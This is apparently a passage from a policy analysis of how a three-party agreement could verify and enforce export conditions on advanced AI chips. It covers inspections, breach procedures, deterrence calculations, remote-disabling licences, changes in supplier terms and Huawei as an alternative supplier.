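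Inspectors could also stay at the data centres permanently. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator has two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Two at each of the five data centres would mean ten people, which is still modest. Keeping two on duty at every site day and night would take about 55 inspectors and cost $165 per chip a year on the same assumptions. That is probably affordable for chips this expensive, but it would be hard to justify unless the condition concerned something as urgent as a forbidden training run.

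### Is the IAEA a good model?

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023, when its supporters included the UN Secretary-General. It soon drew criticism, and Belfield identifies three main objections.

One objection is that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but have no such agreement about AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. This may be too optimistic, since governments can read the same test results and still disagree about what to do. But the objection matters less for export conditions, because a recipient that wants chips can accept a limit on who uses them without sharing the supplier's fears about AI.

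Critics also argue that AI is software, which inspectors can't count the way they count uranium. Belfield answers that training AI depends on chips, and that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

This is a good reply for chips, but it may not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a task that required 100,000 chips would need about 3,700 three years later. An agency trying to prevent one particular capability would have to inspect ever smaller sites, and the staffing estimate shows that this quickly becomes expensive. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be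 much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites made large clusters unnecessary.

The remaining objection is that the IAEA has failed, and the usual example is Iran. Wasil and colleagues describe how an exiled opposition group, not the agency's inspectors, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA also cannot punish states, but it can report them to the UN Security Council, where the response depends on politics.

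Belfield responds that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful at monitoring and at building agreement on safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention, by comparison, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it. In Iran, IAEA inspectors could at least follow up the exposure and establish that the country had broken its obligations. The lack of enforcement power also matters less for chips, because the supplier can stop deliveries without waiting for the Security Council.

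The IAEA's slowness worries me more than any of these because the technology changes every year or two. Its standard agreement for comprehensive inspections dates from the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency was founded. An agency for chips would have to change its rules much faster. Both treaty drafts would let the agency's head change certain technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the council would have to approve any change lasting more than thirty days. A three-party agreement could include the same power, though a recipient would want protection against sudden limits on chips it had already paid for.

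Belfield also concedes that his chip agreement would look like a hierarchy, with some states deciding what others may have. He rejects the charge that it is hostile to China, arguing that US controls cut China off from advanced chips completely, whereas his agreement would offer a way to regain access. That was a reasonable point in 2024, but China would gain less from the offer now that BIS considers H200 sales to China without requiring inspections there.

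Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately instead of arguing about the institution as a whole. This is more useful for an export agreement, which could adopt the agency's matching of shipment reports or its annual evaluation without copying its size, membership or history.

#### What the UN's AI bodies can do

The UN currently has no body that could take over these duties. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who summarise research in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue brings governments and other interested groups together to talk. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

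Neither body can demand a company's records, enter a data centre or rule on whether a state has kept a promise, and both deal only with non-military AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board can explain how verification might work but has no authority to carry it out. The panel could still give an agency independent opinions on technical questions, such as how much computation a dangerous model requires. The supplier and the recipient would have to grant the power to inspect in the agreement they sign.

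## What happens when a condition is broken, or when the supplier changes the terms?

Inspectors will eventually find something they cannot explain. An agreement should settle in advance who asks for an explanation, who decides whether a breach has occurred, and what the supplier may then do. It also needs rules for when the supplier changes the conditions even though the recipient has kept its promises.

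### From an anomaly to a finding

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly officials can act on a suspicion when no stages have been agreed. US officials began investigating the Singapore cloud company in 2024. In June 2025 they visited it with Singaporean authorities and interviewed its chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that NVIDIA put the company on its internal "no sell" list the same month. BIS added it to the Entity List in November 2026, about seventeen months later.

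These decisions require different amounts of proof. NVIDIA could stop selling whenever it liked, and did so after some shipment inspections were obstructed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The committee of US departments behind the listing cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). A criminal conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Megaspeed has therefore lost most of its access to US goods before anyone has established a breach. The risk of a breach may be reason enough to cut off one company, but it would be a poor basis for cutting off a country.

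Suppose that 360 of the 20,000 GB300s at a site stop answering location signals. A three-party agreement could handle it like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Standard of proof | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Agency analysts | A difference that the records do not explain | The chips have been silent for a week |
| Request for explanation | Agency analysts | The same | The operator claims it sent them for repair |
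| Special visit | Head of the agency | Specific facts that give reason to suspect a breach | The repair firm has no record of them |
| Finding | Panel appointed by both governments | More likely than not, or clear and convincing evidence for a severe response | Inspectors find replicas in five racks |
| Response | Supplier, within agreed limits | The panel's finding | The supplier pauses the next shipment |

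The panel should also decide who was responsible. Replicas in five racks are almost conclusive evidence that chips are missing, but a night-shift manager, the company or the government could have removed them. If the government helped to investigate, the response should probably target only the company.

A recipient might refuse the special visit. In such a case, the IAEA's standard comprehensive agreement lets the Board act if the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, but the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. For chips, a refusal could similarly justify pausing supply, but not a finding of "violated".

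Deadlines should depend on how much computation the suspected chips could perform. At 40% utilisation, 360 GB300s would need about 320 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the agency can wait a week for an answer. A 35,000-chip cluster could do as much in about three days, so if its operator stopped sending usage logs, inspectors would have to arrive the next morning.

#### How much proof is enough?

The standard should rise with the damage that a mistaken response would do. If a response costs the recipient M when the suspicion is false, and prevents harm H when it is true, it is worth taking when the probability of a breach is above

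M / (M + H).

A shipment of 7,200 GB300s is worth about $288 million at $40,000 a chip, Epoch AI's rough price for NVIDIA's B300. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a two-week delay costs the recipient about $3.3 million. A 10% suspicion of a breach would justify the delay if it prevented $30 million of harm. Ending supply altogether might cost the recipient $600 million, and the panel would need to be more than 95% sure of a breach to justify that for the same harm prevented.

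The harm from a dangerous AI model is much harder to estimate than the harm from a few stolen racks of chips, so governments will disagree about how large it is. They could at least agree that quick, reversible steps need less proof than permanent ones.

### Choosing a response

The IAEA's Statute has a short sequence for states that break their commitments. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports it to the agency's members and the United Nations. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. An agreement on chips could have more steps:

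| Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective steps, such as extra inspections or replacing a reseller | Days or weeks | Needs the operator's cooperation |
| Pause in new shipments | Immediate | Installed chips keep working |
| No spare parts or software support | Months or years | Slow, and may leave customers with insecure software |
| Listing of companies | Immediate for new orders | Another company may take over the business |
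| Return of the chips | Weeks | Needs the recipient's help |
| Remote disabling | Hours to weeks | Needs special hardware that both sides trust |

Withdrawing spares has a limited effect. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 20,000 chips would lose only about 90 a year, although other parts, such as network equipment and pumps, may fail sooner. If the supplier stops software updates, existing software will keep running, but security holes will go unrepaired and the operator may struggle to run the newest AI models. These measures are most useful against a recipient that intends to keep its data centre for many years.

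Listing a company has a wider effect because banks and suppliers become wary too. BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a red flag, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. But Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, called the Megaspeed listing largely ineffective because BIS had not expressly applied the foreign direct product rule to the company. Foreign-made chips could still reach Megaspeed unless US rules covered them for another reason, as HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) explains.

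Demanding the chips back is a severe response, because 35,000 GB300s at $40,000 each cost $1.4 billion. Few buyers would hand over chips worth that much without a refund, and lenders may have a claim on them. The parties could set the refund in the original contract, for example as a share of the price that falls each year. An honest recipient that had lost its licence through another company's fault would then have a reason to cooperate.

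A government might also respond outside the chip trade, for example with the economic sanctions and visa bans that Scher and colleagues include in their much broader agreement. These would be out of proportion to a missing rack, and fewer states might sign if the supplier reserved the right to use them.

### Why the next shipment matters most

Once a chip is installed and working, the recipient no longer needs the supplier's permission to use it, so the supplier can only threaten to withhold things the recipient will want later. IFP, a US think tank, argues that direct sales end both visibility and control as soon as the hardware crosses the border, whereas an American company that runs a cloud service abroad can revoke a customer's access. A cloud service avoids much of the problem but makes the recipient even more dependent on the supplier.

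The supplier gradually regains leverage as exported chips age. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined processing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so after four years it has about a quarter of the power of NVIDIA's average new chip, a relative decline of roughly 29% a year. This comparison uses TPP, so it overstates the decline for 16-bit work.

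Limited electricity adds to the pressure to upgrade. NVIDIA claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. A data centre with a fixed power supply would quickly fall behind its competitors if it could not buy Rubin chips.

However, chips age too slowly to give the supplier leverage in time to prevent the most serious breaches. A recipient that has just received 35,000 new chips could finish a large forbidden training run in 90 days, long before it needed replacements. The supplier therefore has the least leverage just after a big delivery.

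Splitting the order would help. If the supplier sent five lots of 7,000 chips six months apart, the recipient would still be waiting for 80% of its order when inspectors first visited. The recipient would dislike this, because it would have to wait two years for a full cluster and the last lots might already be outdated. The contract could let it take newer chips in the later lots.

### Does the threat of losing supply deter a breach?

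In the simplest model, a recipient compares the gain from a breach, G, with the value of the supply it could lose, V, multiplied by the chance p of losing it. The threat works if

p × V > G.

The chance p combines detection and response, because a supplier may detect a breach and do nothing. V is the benefit of having the supplier's chips instead of the next best option, after paying for them.

Suppose a recipient with 35,000 GB300s could secretly resell 3,500 of them at a profit of $20,000 each, or $70 million in all. It also plans to buy 20,000 chips a year, and each would bring it a net benefit of $10,000. A three-year cut-off would then cost it $600 million. These figures are assumptions, but they show what matters:

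| Breach and response | Gain | Value of lost supply | Chance of losing supply needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale, three-year cut-off | $70 million | $600 million | 12% |
| Resale, one-year cut-off | $70 million | $200 million | 35% |
| Resale, three-year cut-off, but a rival can replace half the value | $70 million | $300 million | 23% |
| Secret model worth $500 million, three-year cut-off | $500 million | $600 million | 83% |
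| Secret model worth $1 billion, three-year cut-off | $1 billion | $600 million | No chance is high enough |

A random check of 29 chips gives a 95% chance of detecting such a loss. If the supplier acts on only one finding in five, the chance that a loss is both detected and acted on is 19%. That would deter resale if the recipient expected to be cut off for three years, but not for one. The supplier's willingness to act may therefore matter more than a larger sample.

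Even perfect inspections would not deter a government from training a secret model it values at $1 billion or more if the only penalty were the loss of future chips. The agreement would need a way to stop the training before it finished, or another penalty.

This model treats the recipient as one decision-maker, but a reseller may keep the $70 million while the rest of the country bears the loss. A reseller that plans to close next month has no future supply to lose. A refundable deposit would deter such a company better. With a 95% chance of detection, a deposit of just over $21,000 per chip would outweigh the $20,000 profit, as long as someone independent held the money.

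The supplier also loses from a cut-off. Over three years, NVIDIA would lose sales of 60,000 chips, worth $2.4 billion at $40,000 each, and would probably lobby against the cut-off. The calculation also leaves out delay, the recipient's reputation with other trading partners, and the possibility that a proud government will accept a loss rather than give in.

### Should chips have an off-switch?

Remote disabling would give the supplier leverage over chips it has already delivered. There are two main ways to do it. A chip could shut down on receiving a signed command, although an operator could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network. Alternatively, each chip could need a renewable operating licence that expires after a set time, so a disconnected chip would stop when its licence ran out.

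The Chip Security Act would not require either method. It would let officials learn where a chip is but not turn it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Co-sponsor Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before going online.

The best argument for licences is that a stolen chip would soon be useless, so smugglers would have much less to sell. The supplier could also respond to a breach without waiting months for the recipient to need new hardware. But a licence has to be short to stop a large training run. With 30-day licences, 35,000 GB300s could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP between renewals at 40% utilisation, more than four times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Three-day licences would reduce this to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a short technical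 failure in the renewal system might stop the whole data centre.

NVIDIA opposes kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not have them and should not. He argued that any built-in way to control a chip from outside would help hackers. He cited as a warning the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. NVIDIA has since accepted mandatory location software for some customers. This is a much smaller step, because a hacker who took over that software could not use it to turn off a hospital's computers.

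Reber was also writing for Chinese customers. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chip posed "backdoor" security risks, citing calls in Congress to track exported chips. The concern is reasonable, because a country that runs its banks or power grid on foreign chips has to consider what the supplier could do with an off-switch in a war. The regulator may also have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

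Shared control might reduce this fear. For example, a chip could accept a new licence if any two of the supplier, the recipient and the agency signed it. The supplier alone could not stop the chips, because the recipient and the agency could renew the licence, and the recipient alone could not keep them running. The agency would have the deciding vote in every dispute between the supplier and the recipient, so both governments would have to trust it and its computer security a great deal.

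The hardware would remain a problem because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in an operating-licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. Their two-processor design might not solve this. In one version, the device locks if the processors disagree, so the maker of either processor might be able to lock the device by causing a disagreement.

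Operating licences are therefore a poor starting point for a three-party agreement. They might be acceptable later for a few very large clusters that do no essential public work, especially if the recipient could get larger or earlier deliveries in return. They would still not cover chips without the necessary hardware.

### Can the recipient rely on the terms?

A data centre depends on supply conditions for years ahead, and US conditions have changed repeatedly since 2024. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with a 90-day grace period for existing services. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a change from a permitted to a prohibited user now counts as a "transfer", even if the chip never moves, so an operator may later need permission for a business model that was lawful when it bought its chips.

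Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, gives another example of sudden change. In 2026 a US export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable AI model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the Commerce Department authorised its release to about a hundred American institutions. European officials publicly complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. The case concerned a model rather than chips, but a recipient's planners would probably draw the same lesson from it.

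Unreliable terms also weaken deterrence. If there is a chance q that the supplier will cut off even a recipient that complies, the threat works only if

(p − q) × V > G.

In the resale example, a 19% chance of losing supply after a breach was enough to deter resale. But if the recipient thinks it has a 10% chance of losing supply even while complying, a breach raises its risk by only 9 percentage points. The expected penalty then falls to $54 million, less than the $70 million gain from resale. A supplier that wants to deter breaches therefore has an interest in limiting its own discretion to cut off supply.

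#### Limits the supplier could accept

The supplier could fix the conditions on each delivery for the chips' main working life, perhaps four years, and apply new conditions only to later shipments. This would protect the recipient's investment but prevent the supplier from closing an unforeseen loophole for chips already delivered. The agreement could allow changes to the conditions on installed chips if the panel approved them or the supplier paid the cost of compliance.

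For other changes, six months' notice would give operators time to end contracts and find new customers. The supplier would want an exception for emergencies, such as the right to pause shipments at once for up to 30 days. Supply would then resume unless the agency had found a condition "not verified" or "violated". This would also give the agency a deadline, so it could not hold up shipments by putting off a difficult decision.

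Arbitrators could rule on whether a cut-off followed these terms. They could not make the United States issue a licence, but they could award compensation. The supplier could set aside money for that when it signed the agreement. World Trade Organization rules offer much less protection. China challenged the US chip controls there in 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation had no right to judge its national security decisions.

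A recipient can also protect itself by stocking spare chips. An installation of 35,000 chips would need about 630 spares over four years, at a cost of roughly $25 million. The agency could keep them under seal in the recipient's country. The supplier could then no longer threaten to withhold spares, which is one of its weaker threats, and a dispute over small parts would not put the recipient at risk.

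None of this would bind the United States completely. Congress has largely exempted export-control rules from the law that normally requires agencies to give notice and lets courts review their decisions, so BIS can rewrite a regulation quickly. A treaty or statute would be harder to change, but Congress can override either with a later law, as happened when new legislation interrupted the fuel supply for India's Tarapur nuclear plant. NVIDIA now supports legislation that would give the remote-access rules explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The same bill could, in principle, include notice periods for recipients that accept inspection.

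The United States might refuse all these limits, since flexibility is valuable when the technology changes fast. In that case the recipient should expect less from the agreement and might reasonably offer less access in return. IFP notes that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing. Brazil and Indonesia are also among the five countries that need licences under the November rule.

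### Could a recipient buy from Huawei instead?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips and the most likely alternative for a state that falls out with the United States. For now it could not replace NVIDIA for a large buyer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of what NVIDIA will produce, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the real gap is probably wider.

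To match 35,000 GB300s on paper, a country would need about 260,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, more than a sixth of the company's expected output for the year. Huawei is unlikely to have that many to spare. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that it could not even meet demand in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei sends only limited volumes to "some countries where demand is particularly strong".

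Small buyers could more easily turn to China. A country that wants the equivalent of 5,000 H100s would need less than 1% of Huawei's output, and the Chinese government might supply that to improve relations. IFP expects China to compete in such markets by bundling modest numbers of chips with other technology. The threat to withhold US chips is therefore strongest against countries that want the largest data centres, where verification also matters most.

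Huawei's chips are also more competitive for running finished models than for training them. How fast a model runs often depends on how quickly the chip can read its memory. If the Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about the same memory bandwidth per dollar as NVIDIA's B300, but less than a third of the arithmetic. A recipient that mostly wants to serve chatbots could switch to Huawei more easily than one that wants to train a leading model.

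The position will probably not change quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail NVIDIA's by three to four years until at least 2030, mainly because China cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory or the densest processors. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei's Ascend chips also take longer to make, about eight months against about three for comparable chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

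These are forecasts by one research group, and a breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing could overturn them. Politics could also affect the supply of chips sooner than technology does. For instance, if Chinese companies bought large numbers of NVIDIA's H200s, Huawei might have more of its own chips to export. An agreement whose main penalty is cutting off supply should therefore be reviewed whenever the recipient's other options for getting chips change much.

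#### Agreement among suppliers

The United States does not control the whole supply chain, which depends on chip factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and factory equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. If the chain is as concentrated as Belfield describes, a small group of governments could coordinate most supply, but one of them could undermine a cut-off by refusing to take part.

At a minimum, these governments would have to agree on which chips and parts the agreement covers, treat the agency's findings the same way, and tell one another when they refuse a sale. Under a useful Nuclear Suppliers Group rule, if one member has refused to sell a dual-use item, another member should consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The United States and Japan similarly consulted each other on supercomputer sales. Sharing the cost of lost sales might help, because a country will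 find it hard to maintain a cut-off that hurts only its own exporters.

Control over parts still gives these governments some influence over Huawei. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. This influence will shrink as China replaces foreign parts with its own.

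After that, only an agreement with China would prevent a recipient from switching suppliers, but the United States and China have little incentive to enforce each other's export conditions. They might agree to a narrower deal, in which each promised not to supply large clusters to a state that the agency had found in violation. China would probably ask to help choose the inspectors, and for the same rule to apply to America's friends.
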